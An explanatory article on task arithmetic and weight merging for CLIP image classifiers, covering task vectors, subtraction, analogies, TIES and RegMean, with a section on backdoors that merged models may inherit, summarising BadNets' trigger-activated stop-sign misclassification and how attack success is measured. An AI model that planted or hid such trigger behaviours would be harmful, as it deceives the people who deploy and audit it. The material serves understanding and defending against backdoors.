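# Task arithmetic for vision models: transferring and merging fine-tuned weights, and the hidden behaviours that come with them

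## Vision models, fine-tuning and backdoors

Task arithmetic is a method for changing what a neural network can do by adding and subtracting lists of numbers. Fine-tuning a network on a task shifts its weights, and a developer can scale that shift, called the task vector, add it to another copy of the network, or subtract it. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, by Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, introduced the method in December 2022. Much of the work since then has used image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. The method is attractive because one developer can combine skills that several strangers trained separately into a single model. But the merged model can also inherit other behaviours the strangers may have trained. Security researchers have concentrated on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when an image contains a particular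 pattern.

### Weights, pre-training and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an image into an answer by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds another set of learned numbers and applies a simple non-linear function. The learned numbers of all the layers, written one after another, form a single list, usually called θ. The list has tens of millions of entries for the smaller models in this literature and hundreds of millions for the larger ones.

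Two networks with the same architecture have lists of weights of the same length, so anyone can add or average them entry by entry, but the result may not work. The units inside a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, and two networks trained from different random starting points will almost certainly have them in different orders. Averaging such networks mixes unrelated features and usually produces a network that performs much worse than either. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that a shared starting point removes most of this difficulty, because training from the same weights tends to keep each unit in its original role.

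Pre-training, the first, long training run on a broad collection of data, supplies that starting point. An algorithm repeatedly measures the network's error on a batch of examples and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the error. Fine-tuning is the same procedure; *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes it as ordinary training that starts from the pre-trained weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, stored as a file that people upload and download. The pre-trained checkpoint from which fine-tuning starts is the base model, and a fine-tuned checkpoint that goes into a merge is a source model.

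Pre-training takes far more compute than fine-tuning. The largest CLIP model of the type common in merging research took 12 days to pre-train on 256 graphics processors. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the same kind of model with 2,000 steps of 128 images each, and estimated that pre-training took around 10,000 times as much compute as their procedure. As a result, few groups can make a base model, but a great many can fine-tune one to make a source model.

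### How CLIP classifies an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce embeddings (vectors of a few hundred numbers) in the same space. Training adjusted both encoders on batches of 32,768 image–text pairs so that each image's embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as its own text's embedding and away from the embeddings of the other texts in the batch. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measures how close two embeddings are.

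To classify an image, the user supplies a list of class names. Each name is inserted into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns the result into an embedding. The image encoder produces an embedding of the image, and the prediction is the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with it. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training on the task. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2%, matching an older network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. It did much worse on specialised material, including satellite images and German traffic signs, where fine-tuning can help a lot.

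Fine-tuning an ordinary classifier for a new task requires a new output layer with one row of weights per class. A model for 196 types of car gets 196 rows and a model for handwritten digits gets ten. These two layers cannot be added because they have different shapes and their rows don't correspond. In CLIP, class embeddings from the text encoder serve as the output layer, so researchers usually freeze the text encoder's weights and fine-tune only the image encoder. In the patching study, Ilharco and colleagues compared this with training a classification layer and found a negligible difference in accuracy on three datasets. Freezing also takes less compute, since the class embeddings need computing only once per task.

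This helps merging because every source model has the same set of weights, in the same shapes, and a class such as "stop sign" has the same embedding in all of them. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) write in *BadMerging* that merging methods keep the text encoder frozen partly because shared embeddings prevent conflicts between the models' feature spaces. The merged model then needs no output layer of its own, since the user supplies the class names for each task. This makes the standard evaluation somewhat easier than it may sound, because a merged model tested on digits only has to choose among ten digits and never has to tell a digit from a car.

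### The eight-task benchmark

Most results on task arithmetic in vision come from the same eight datasets. They descend from the patching study, which looked for tasks where a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features beat zero-shot CLIP by more than 10 percentage points. Nine qualified. Ilharco and colleagues kept eight of them for task arithmetic, leaving out one on judging the distance to the nearest car. The accuracies below are theirs, for ViT-B/32, the smallest of the three CLIP image encoders in common use. (ViT stands for vision transformer, B for "base" size, and 32 for the width in pixels of the patches into which the encoder cuts an image; ViT-L/14 is a larger model with finer patches.)

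| Dataset | Images | Classes | Training images | Base model (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | makes and models of car | 196 | 7,330 | 59.6 | 79.2 |
| DTD | textures | 47 | 3,384 | 44.1 | 78.7 |
| EuroSAT | land use from satellites | 10 | 21,600 | 45.9 | 98.6 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 23,976 | 32.5 | 98.5 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 55,000 | 48.7 | 99.6 |
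| RESISC45 | scenes from above | 45 | 17,010 | 60.7 | 95.0 |
| SUN397 | indoor and outdoor scenes | 397 | 17,865 | 63.2 | 75.1 |
| SVHN | house numbers in street photographs | 10 | 68,257 | 31.5 | 97.2 |

Fine-tuning a separate model for each task raises the average from 48.3% to 90.2%. For ViT-L/14, the average rises from 64.8% to 94.0%. The benchmark therefore favours tasks that fine-tuning improves a lot, as expected given how its makers chose them, and is less informative about tasks that CLIP already handles well. The eight tasks are also not fully independent. MNIST and SVHN both contain digits, which also appear on many traffic signs, and two of the datasets show the ground from above.

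Because the tasks differ so much in difficulty, researchers often report normalised accuracy. This is a model's accuracy on a task divided by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on that task alone, so each fine-tuned model scores 100% on its own task. A merged ViT-B/32 that scored 70% on SUN397 would have a normalised accuracy of 93%, since the model fine-tuned on SUN397 reaches only 75.1%. The same 70% on GTSRB would give a normalised accuracy of 71%.

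Even before any merging, the base model has a normalised accuracy of 84% on SUN397, 33% on GTSRB and about 55% on average, calculated by dividing its accuracies in the table by the fine-tuned ones. A merged model with 90% normalised accuracy on SUN397 therefore achieves little more than a third of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning.

The benchmark has changed little in four years. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests on nine vision tasks, which include all of the original eight except SVHN, plus facial expression and food recognition. Merged models still perform worse than the individual ones.

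### From averaging weights to task arithmetic

Song and Zheng trace the idea of merging to two results from 2018. One group found that curved paths of low error connect independently trained networks. Another averaged the checkpoints of a single training run and got a network that did better on new data than the final checkpoint.

*Model soups* (March 2022) extended averaging to separate fine-tuning runs. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times with different training settings. The best of these models, the one that would usually be kept, had an accuracy of 80.38%. Averaging the weights of all 72 gave 79.97%. A "greedy soup", which adds models to the average from best to worst, skipping any that lower its accuracy on held-out images, gave 81.03%. Both averages beat the best single model by about three points on altered versions of the test, such as sketches in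 place of photographs. An ensemble, which runs all the models and averages their predictions, reached 81.19% on ImageNet but takes 72 times as much compute to run as a single model.

All the ingredients of that soup had learned the same task. The patching study of August 2022 asked whether weights could also carry a new task into a model without damaging old ones, since plain fine-tuning tends to do such damage: the eight fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models average 48.2% on ImageNet, where the base model reaches 63.4%. Ilharco and colleagues took a point on the straight line between the base weights and the fine-tuned weights,

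θ_patched = (1 − α) θ_base + α θ_fine-tuned,

with α between 0 and 1, and chose α on held-out images. Applied to ViT-L/14, one task at a time, this raised accuracy on nine tasks by 15 to 60 percentage points and cost less than one point on ImageNet. They also saw learning spill over. Patching with half of the EuroSAT classes raised accuracy on the other half from 79.9% to 87.2%, although no image from those classes had been in the training data. A change in the weights can evidently carry more than the labels that produced it.

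The same study also patched several tasks at once by averaging models fine-tuned on each. This improved on the base model but did worse than training on all the tasks together or one after another. Task arithmetic, introduced four months later, built on this weakest variant by treating the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights as a separate quantity. Any point on the line between the base and fine-tuned weights is the base model plus a fraction of that change. A developer can also add more than the full change, subtract it, or add up the changes from several tasks without averaging them.

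### Why people merge public checkpoints

Merging can combine the skills of models that already exist. By late 2022, Ilharco and colleagues had counted over 3,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, that shared one base, the language model BERT. Someone who wants several of these skills in one model could instead fine-tune once on the training data for all of them, but that data may be large, lost or private. *Model Merging* (2026) points to cases where clients cannot share their data but can each train a model and contribute its weights. Merging needs only element-wise arithmetic on the weight files. The result is a single model that is the same size as each original and takes no more compute to run, so there is no need to store several models and choose between them.

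Many merging methods use held-out examples to decide how strongly to weight each source model, so the claim that merging needs no data calls for some caution. Yang and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data for this purpose, then tried fine-tuning the base model on that tenth. On the vision tasks, the fine-tuned model beat plain task arithmetic and two of its well-known refinements. Starting the same fine-tuning from a merged model did better still, so merging did help, but the argument that merging avoids the need for data is strongest for a developer who has no examples at all.

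Such a developer is also badly placed to check what a downloaded model does.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a backdoored traffic-sign classifier might work normally except that it classifies any sign with a small yellow sticker as "stop". The sticker is the trigger and "stop" is the target class. The attacker creates this flaw deliberately and chooses the trigger, whereas an adversarial example is an image altered to exploit a flaw in an honestly trained model. Attackers most often plant backdoors through the training data, though *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, also lists malicious training code and direct changes to the weights.

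Two numbers describe such a model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary images without the trigger. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that it classifies as the target class. If a tester puts the sticker on 1,000 signs and 930 come out as "stop", the ASR is 93%. The 1,000 should not include real stop signs, for which "stop" is simply the right answer, and *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) writes this into the definition:

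ASR = P( ŷ(T(x)) = y_t | y ≠ y_t ),

where x is an image, y its true class, T the operation that adds the trigger, ŷ the model's answer and y_t the target class.

Even a model without a backdoor rarely has an ASR of zero, because it makes ordinary mistakes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured this error rate on models trained with clean labels. The models classified only 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. An ASR of 6% after a defence may therefore mean that the backdoor is gone or that much of it remains, depending on how similar the two classes are.

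High accuracy on clean images does not show that a model is free of backdoors. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained three detectors for American traffic signs to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever a trigger the size of a Post-it note was present. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. On clean images, the backdoored detectors had average accuracies of 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, close enough to the 90.0% of a detector trained without a backdoor to pass a customer's acceptance test. They misclassified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the stop signs with a trigger. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

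## Computing, adding and subtracting a task vector

The traffic-sign detectors in *BadNets* stored the backdoor and the normal ability to detect signs in the same set of weights. Task arithmetic copies weight changes from one model to another, with no step that separates wanted changes from unwanted ones.

### From two checkpoints to a task vector

A developer first fine-tunes the base model on one task. Ilharco and colleagues trained on each of the eight datasets for 2,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, rose during the first 200 steps and then gradually declined. They froze the class embeddings, so only the image encoder changed.

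The task vector is the difference between the weights after and before fine-tuning:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre,

where θ_ft stands for the fine-tuned weights and θ_pre for the weights of the base model (θ_base in the patching formula). The subtraction works entry by entry, so τ has one number for every weight in the image encoder and takes up about as much disk space as the encoder itself. A positive entry means that fine-tuning raised that weight, and a negative entry means that fine-tuning lowered it.

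To apply the vector, the developer multiplies it by a scaling coefficient λ and adds the result to a model's weights θ:

θ_new = θ + λτ.

The starting point θ can be the base model or another model with the same architecture. If θ is the base model and λ is 1, the result is the fine-tuned model: θ_pre + (θ_ft − θ_pre) = θ_ft. Values of λ between 0 and 1 give the patched models described earlier, values above 1 move the weights further than fine-tuning did, and negative values subtract the vector.

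Many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, beside it. The layer then behaves as if its weights were W + sBA, where s is a fixed constant. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, point out that sBA is already the task vector for that layer. They advise against merging the A and B matrices of different models separately. One reason to avoid this is that (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) contains the products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which neither fine-tuning run produced.

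ResNets, an older type of image network, contain batch-normalisation layers, which store running averages of the signals that passed through them in training. Those averages fit one particular set of weights, and recomputing them requires data. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) therefore leaves these layers out of the task vector and keeps their values from the model being repaired. CLIP's vision transformers avoid this problem because their normalisation layers store no running averages.

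### A model with three weights

Suppose a model has only three weights, and two developers each fine-tune a copy of it on a different task, making models A and B.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Model A | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| τ_A = A − base | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| τ_B = B − base | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Base + 0.5 (τ_A + τ_B) | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.25 |
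| Base + 1.0 (τ_A + τ_B) | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Base − 1.0 τ_A | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

Adding both vectors at λ = 0.5 gives (1.1, −0.3, 0.25), the plain average of models A and B, as it would for any two models fine-tuned from the same base. At λ = 1, weight 1 has model A's value and weight 2 has model B's, because only one of the two runs changed each of them. Task A lowered weight 3 by 0.1 and task B raised it by 0.2, so it ends at 0.3, between the two models' values.

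In a real network, ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, so the vectors overlap almost everywhere. Developers can't tell from the numbers alone whether an overlap does any harm, because some weights can change a lot with little effect on the output, while small changes to others matter a lot. They have to test the merged model.

### Choosing the scaling coefficient

The formula does not determine λ, so Ilharco and colleagues tried the 21 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and compared the resulting models on held-out images. Testing a value takes one evaluation and no training, so tuning λ requires much less compute than tuning the settings of a training run.

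If the only aim is accuracy on the new task, λ needs little tuning for a single vector, since λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Smaller values matter when the developer also wants to keep the base model's abilities. Fine-tuning erodes these more in some models than in others. ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy fell by about three points on average (from 75.5% to 72.6%), far less than ViT-B/32's.

Subtraction needs a different rule for choosing λ, because it should lower accuracy on the target task without changing the model's other behaviour. The usual solution is to measure accuracy on a control task, which the edit should not affect. Ilharco and colleagues used ImageNet and took the largest λ at which the model kept at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy.

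### Subtracting a task vector

If adding τ to the pre-trained weights improves a task, subtracting it should make the model worse at that task. The edited model is θ_pre − λτ. A company might do this to remove an ability that the law or its own policy forbids, such as reading text or recognising faces in photographs.

Ilharco and colleagues subtracted each of the eight task vectors from CLIP in turn and compared the results with two alternatives, gradient ascent and a random vector. Gradient ascent trains on the same images as fine-tuning but adjusts the weights to increase the error. The random vector has random entries, scaled so that its length in each layer matches that of the task vector. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

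| Edit | ViT-B/32, target tasks | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-L/14, target tasks | ViT-L/14, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 48.3 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| Random vector | 45.7 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Subtracted task vector | 24.0 | 60.9 | 19.0 | 72.9 |

For ViT-L/14, subtraction lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0% and ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%. The ImageNet loss is small partly because the 95% rule would have rejected anything below 71.7%. The random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much, but it lowered accuracy on the target tasks by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the task vector. The forgetting therefore depends on the direction of the change, not only its size.

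The table is somewhat unfair to gradient ascent, which does very badly there, because it shows the method only at full strength. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues also interpolated between the base model and the gradient-ascent model, which amounts to giving gradient ascent its own λ. The interpolated models had a better balance of forgetting and ImageNet accuracy than the ones made by subtraction. Subtraction still has the practical advantage of working with an ordinary fine-tuned checkpoint, which someone else may already have published.

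The effect also varied widely around the average. On ViT-L/14, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7% on MNIST and from 50.6% to 6.5% on traffic signs, but only from 68.3% to 50.8% on SUN397 and from 77.8% to 32.0% on Cars. One possible reason was that ImageNet, the control task, also contains vehicles and buildings, so the 95% rule protected SUN397 and Cars. When Ilharco and colleagues removed the overlapping classes from the control task and repeated the test, Cars stayed at 32.0% and SUN397 fell only to 48.1%, so overlap explains little. The gain from fine-tuning was a better predictor. Subtraction lowered accuracy a lot on tasks where fine-tuning had raised it a lot. Where the base model was already good, the vector gave a less clear direction to reverse. This limits the method, since people will often want to remove something that a model already does well.

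The MNIST result is also odd because the edited model's 2.7% accuracy is well below the roughly 10% expected from random guessing. To be wrong that consistently, the model must still distinguish the digits to some extent while giving them the wrong labels. Low accuracy after subtraction is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, repeated the CLIP test with the same 95% rule and got nearly the same result for ViT-L/14. Subtraction lowered accuracy on the target tasks from 65.5% to 20.6% and left ImageNet accuracy at 72.7%. Subtraction worked better with their own fine-tuning method, which updates only the 1 to 10% of weights that least affect the base model's output. It lowered accuracy on the target tasks to 10.7% and left ImageNet accuracy at 73.6%. Subtraction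 was much weaker on T5, a family of language models. The largest version fell from 51.7% to 41.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 37.2% with their method.

Developers can also use subtraction to reduce an unwanted behaviour if they first train a model to show more of it. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8% and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Researchers later tried the same approach on backdoors.

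### Side effects on other skills

A single control task gives little evidence of what else subtraction may damage. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, checked for damage more widely in robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They took a policy trained on ten skills, such as opening a drawer, subtracted the vector of one skill at a time, and then tested all ten.

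At λ = 1, subtraction worked roughly as hoped for five of the ten skills. Success on the target fell to 15% or less, and the other skills kept 58% of their usual success on average. Subtraction failed to remove three other skills, two of which showed no loss at all. For the remaining two, it removed the target skill but also nearly all the others. A random vector of the same length had much less effect on the target, as in the CLIP test.

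Wang and colleagues then tuned λ separately for the five skills that had responded and tested the edited policies from new starting positions. None of the five target skills succeeded even once in 20 attempts. The other nine skills kept an average of 52% of their usual success, ranging from 78% for one edit to 4% for another, and four of the five edits reduced at least one unrelated skill to zero. Subtracting two vectors together reduced the remaining skills to 10%, and subtracting three or more made the policy fail at everything. A relearning test on one skill suggested that subtraction had masked the skill and that further training can quickly restore it.

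Robots are a harder case than image classifiers because a small error early in a movement can spoil the rest of it. But Wang and colleagues also checked nine controls, while the CLIP study checked one, so some of the difference may come from the broader testing. Anyone who subtracts a vector from a CLIP model should at least test the other tasks people use that model for.

### Task analogies

Task vectors can also stand in for missing data when four tasks form an analogy of the kind "A is to B as C is to D". A developer who has data for the first three but not for D can estimate its vector as

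τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A).

The base weights cancel inside the brackets, so τ_B − τ_A is the difference between the two fine-tuned models' weights. If A is photographs of dogs and B is photographs of lions, that difference should contain whatever distinguishes lions from dogs. Adding it to τ_C, where C is sketches of dogs, should then help with D, sketches of lions.

Ilharco and colleagues tested this with 125 classes that appear both in ImageNet and in a collection of hand-drawn sketches. They split the classes in half, which gave four groups: photographs and sketches of each half. They treated each group in turn as the missing one, fine-tuned CLIP separately on each of the other three for 500 steps, and combined the resulting vectors. Accuracy on the missing group rose by 3.4 percentage points over the base model, on average across the four groups and three sizes of CLIP. Collecting and labelling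 about one hundred images of the missing group, fewer than two per class, would have given roughly the same gain.

Nearly all of the gain was on sketches. Averaged over the three models, accuracy rose by about 6.3 points when the missing group was sketches and by about 0.5 points when it was photographs, which CLIP already classified well. The edited model's lead shrank when Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned both it and the base model on a small number of images from the missing group. At four images per class, the lead was between 0.2 and 1.1 points, depending on the size of CLIP. They compared the edited models with the base model but not with one that had received only the sketch vector τ_C, so part of the gain on sketches may have come from training on drawings in general.

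These experiments normally used one λ for the whole expression. Giving each of the three vectors its own coefficient added another 0.7 points but required about a thousand evaluations instead of ten. The best values were similar, 0.32 for τ_B and τ_C and 0.28 for τ_A.

A smaller experiment used 50 images each of kings, queens, men and women. Because CLIP can already match these words to images, Ilharco and colleagues trained it to label the images "something", a name the base model never gave them. They built a vector for kings as queen + man − woman. The edited ViT-L/14 labelled all the king images "something" out of 1,001 options, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by only one point. The result is less striking than it seems, because all three source models had learned to give that same label to pictures of people, and the test did not measure how often the edited model also gave it to queens.

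### Which fine-tuned models give usable vectors

The models need the same architecture and, as with plain averaging, the same base model. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) notes that the method has had this restriction from the start, though researchers have begun to find ways around it. The restriction is easy to break by accident, because encoders from separate pre-trained families, such as CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, can have exactly the same shape. Adding a vector from one to the other then runs without an error, even though corresponding entries refer to unrelated features.

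The learning rate used in fine-tuning also affects how well task vectors add. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on MNIST and EuroSAT at several rates and added the two vectors. As the rate rose, the merged model lost accuracy faster than the individual models did, so they recommended caution with large learning rates. A rate can also be too low. In *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) merged versions of CLIP ViT-B/16 they had fine-tuned on two sets of aerial and satellite images. The best merged models came from a rate of 0.00003, three times the rate in the original experiments. Lower rates did worse and made the result more sensitive to λ, while 0.0001 was too high.

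Zhang and colleagues attribute this to random noise in training. Each step uses a small sample of the data, so its direction is partly random, and a higher learning rate or a smaller batch makes these random movements larger. Models trained with too little noise gained almost nothing from merging, and too much noise made models unstable. Models trained at a high learning rate also merged poorly with models trained at other rates, which is a problem for anyone merging checkpoints from strangers who chose their own settings. The random seed matters far less. Ilharco and colleagues trained five models each for MNIST and EuroSAT with different seeds, and all 25 pairings of an MNIST model with a EuroSAT model gave about the same accuracy.

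Fine-tuning does not need to run for long. Ilharco and colleagues saved intermediate task vectors during their 2,000-step fine-tuning runs and measured the cosine similarity of each with the final one. The direction settled early, and the accuracy from adding the MNIST and EuroSAT vectors stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, offer an explanation. The gradient ∇L is the list of numbers that tells, for each weight, how fast the error L rises as that weight rises. In the simplest form of training, the algorithm computes the gradient on the whole dataset and takes one step against it, with learning rate η. After one pass through the data, the fine-tuned weights are θ_pre − η∇L(θ_pre), and subtracting the base weights gives

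τ = −η∇L(θ_pre).

The task vector is then the base model's direction of steepest improvement, multiplied by the learning rate. Real fine-tuning takes many steps on small batches with a more elaborate algorithm, so the equation doesn't hold exactly. But Zhou and colleagues found that the gradients of the first five passes all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of the first pass, so the later passes mostly continued in the same direction. Merging models after one pass gave about the same accuracy as merging fully trained ones.

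One pass is a rather loose measure, though, because the number of steps it takes depends on the size of the dataset. In batches of 128 images, a pass takes about 57 steps for Cars and about 533 for SVHN. The standard 2,000 steps are therefore about 35 passes through Cars but fewer than four through SVHN.

Horoi and colleagues found that long fine-tuning makes the merged model less accurate. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on the eight tasks for between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged the models by task arithmetic. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the average accuracy of the individual models rose from 88.4% to 90.0%, but that of the merged model fell from 72.7% to 69.8%. The effect was stronger with LoRA, where the merged model's accuracy fell from 67.0% at 128 steps to 61.1% at 2,048.

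They trace the damage to a small number of difficult images. After the first hundred steps, the hardest tenth of the training images accounted for more than half of the remaining error, and the models increasingly memorised them individually. This required weight changes that were specific to each task and conflicted more often with the changes for other tasks. Merging then undid much of the memorisation. Of the images that the individual models classified correctly but the merged model did not, more than half were among the hardest 30%. But leaving the hardest images out of training made the merged models worse, so the images are useful and the problem is training on them for too long.

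Stopping each fine-tuning run soon after its validation accuracy levelled off gave merged models about as good as those from the best fixed number of steps. Horoi and colleagues therefore suggest that developers publish a checkpoint from around that point along with the final one. Someone who has only the final checkpoint can shrink its task vector with a smaller λ, but this shrinks the useful early changes as much as the late memorisation.

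## Merging several task vectors into one model

The choice of λ becomes harder when a developer adds several task vectors to the same base model. Each vector has to be large enough to improve its own task and small enough to leave the other tasks alone. Many merging methods try to ease this conflict, and de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Task Alignment*, write most of them as versions of one formula:

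θ_merged = θ_pre + Σᵢ λᵢ φ(τᵢ).

Here τᵢ is the task vector of the i-th source model, φ is an operation that edits the vector, and λᵢ is the scaling coefficient for the edited vector. The coefficient can be shared by all tasks or set separately for each task, layer or weight. Simple averaging of T models leaves the vectors unedited and sets every coefficient to 1/T. Task arithmetic also leaves them unedited but tunes one shared λ. Later methods edit the vectors, choose the coefficients in another way, or do both. The formula describes some of these methods only approximately, because how they edit each vector depends on all the others.

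### What plain addition achieves

Ilharco and colleagues first added the eight CLIP task vectors in pairs. Each merged model did nearly as well on its two tasks as two models fine-tuned separately, with an average normalised accuracy of 98.9%.

Ilharco and colleagues then merged every possible subset of the eight task vectors and tested each merged model on all eight tasks. Accuracy rose with the number of vectors available. With all eight available, the best merged model reached a normalised accuracy of 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for a single model fine-tuned on all eight tasks together. The best model for a given set of vectors often left some of them out. On only the tasks whose vectors were in the merge, small merges came close to the models fine-tuned on each task individually, and larger merges fell further behind.

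The 91.2% probably comes from a large model. In tests by de Jorge and colleagues, task arithmetic on the same eight tasks reached a normalised accuracy of about 89% with ViT-L/14 but only 77% with ViT-B/32.

All of these merges used one λ for the whole sum. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best, though the best value varied a lot between merges. With eight vectors, λ = 0.3 adds 2.4 times as much of each vector as simple averaging, where λ is 0.125. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) tested a default λ of 0.4 for developers who have no held-out images to tune it on. On ViT-L/14, the default gave 83.3% accuracy, only slightly below the 84.5% reached by tuning λ. On ViT-B/32, it gave 60.4%, compared with 70.1% after tuning, and was worse than simple averaging, which reached 65.8%.

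### Interference

Interference is the drop in performance on one task caused by adding the task vectors of others. According to Iurada and colleagues, it occurs when fine-tuning on one task changes weights that another task depends on. Their sparse fine-tuning tries to prevent this by leaving those weights unchanged. Most merging methods instead have to work with source models that are already trained.

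Yadav and colleagues distinguish two ways in which task vectors interfere with each other. In the first, changes that do nothing useful dilute the useful ones. Suppose a weight matters to only one of eight tasks. Fine-tuning on that task raised it by 0.8, while the other seven runs barely changed it. Averaging shrinks the useful change to about 0.1. A larger λ restores it, but also enlarges every useless change elsewhere in the network.

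The other is that two task vectors can change the same weight in opposite directions, so adding them partly cancels both changes.

The evidence comes mainly from language models fine-tuned on eleven tasks. Keeping only the largest 20% of entries in each task vector and setting the rest to zero gave about the same accuracy as the full vector. Reversing the signs of those large entries made accuracy collapse, while reversing the signs of the other 80% made little difference. Even among the large entries, sign conflicts appeared with as few as two models and became more common with more models. They also appeared between models fine-tuned on the same task, so a conflict doesn't always mean that two tasks are incompatible.

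### TIES: trimming and voting

TIES, the method that Yadav and colleagues built on these findings, stands for "trim, elect sign and merge". It has three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest entries by absolute value, usually the top 20%, and set the others to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining entries from all tasks. The sign of the total becomes the sign for that weight, so large changes count for more than small ones.
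3. Merge: for each weight, average only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign.

The developer then multiplies the resulting vector by λ and adds it to the base model.

The three-weight model from the previous section has a conflict on its third weight, which task A lowered by 0.1 and task B raised by 0.2. Suppose that trimming keeps the two largest entries of each vector, so both changes survive. Their total is +0.1, so the elected sign is positive. The merge step discards task A's change and keeps task B's, and at λ = 1 the weight goes from 0.2 to 0.4, its value in model B. Plain addition gave 0.3, which neither model had. If trimming had kept only the largest entry of each vector, both changes to the third weight would have disappeared and it would have stayed at 0.2. TIES thus resolves a conflict by keeping one task's change or dropping both, without checking whether task A needed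 its change.

On the eight vision tasks, TIES reached 73.6% with ViT-B/32 and 86.0% with ViT-L/14, compared with 70.1% and 84.5% for task arithmetic. TIES also depends less on held-out images. It still reached 72.4% and 86.0% with fixed settings (top 20% and λ = 1) that Yadav and colleagues had chosen on language models.

The sign election is the weakest step. In a test on language models, Yadav and colleagues replaced the elected signs with those from a model trained on all eleven tasks together. Average accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1%. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from wrong signs rather than from the magnitudes in the separate task vectors. Borrowing the signs is not a practical fix, because a developer who has the jointly trained model doesn't need to merge.

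Several related methods also edit the vectors entry by entry. Breadcrumbs removes the smallest entries and also the largest, which it treats as outliers. Consensus merging keeps only weights that matter to more than one task. In the comparison by de Jorge and colleagues, TIES scored 74.8% on ViT-B/32 and Consensus scored 74.9%.

### Using data to set the weights

RegMean, which *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022) introduced, sets the merged weights by looking at what each layer computes. Let Xᵢ be the inputs that a layer receives on images from task i, and Wᵢ the layer's weights in the model fine-tuned on that task. RegMean looks for one matrix W whose outputs are as close as possible to those of all the source models, each on its own task's inputs. In other words, it minimises

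Σᵢ ‖XᵢW − XᵢWᵢ‖².

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

W = (Σᵢ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σᵢ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ.

The result is a kind of weighted average, in which each task counts for more in the weights on inputs it uses more. If a layer had a single input, and the squares of its values summed to 9 for task A and 1 for task B, the merged weight would be 0.9 times A's weight plus 0.1 times B's.

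"Dataless" in the title means that the person merging needs no images. Somebody with the training data must still compute the matrices XᵢᵀXᵢ and share them, and Yadav and colleagues note that they take up as much space as the model. Few public checkpoints come with these matrices. In the same tests as TIES, RegMean reached 71.8% on ViT-B/32, slightly above task arithmetic, and 83.7% on ViT-L/14, slightly below it.

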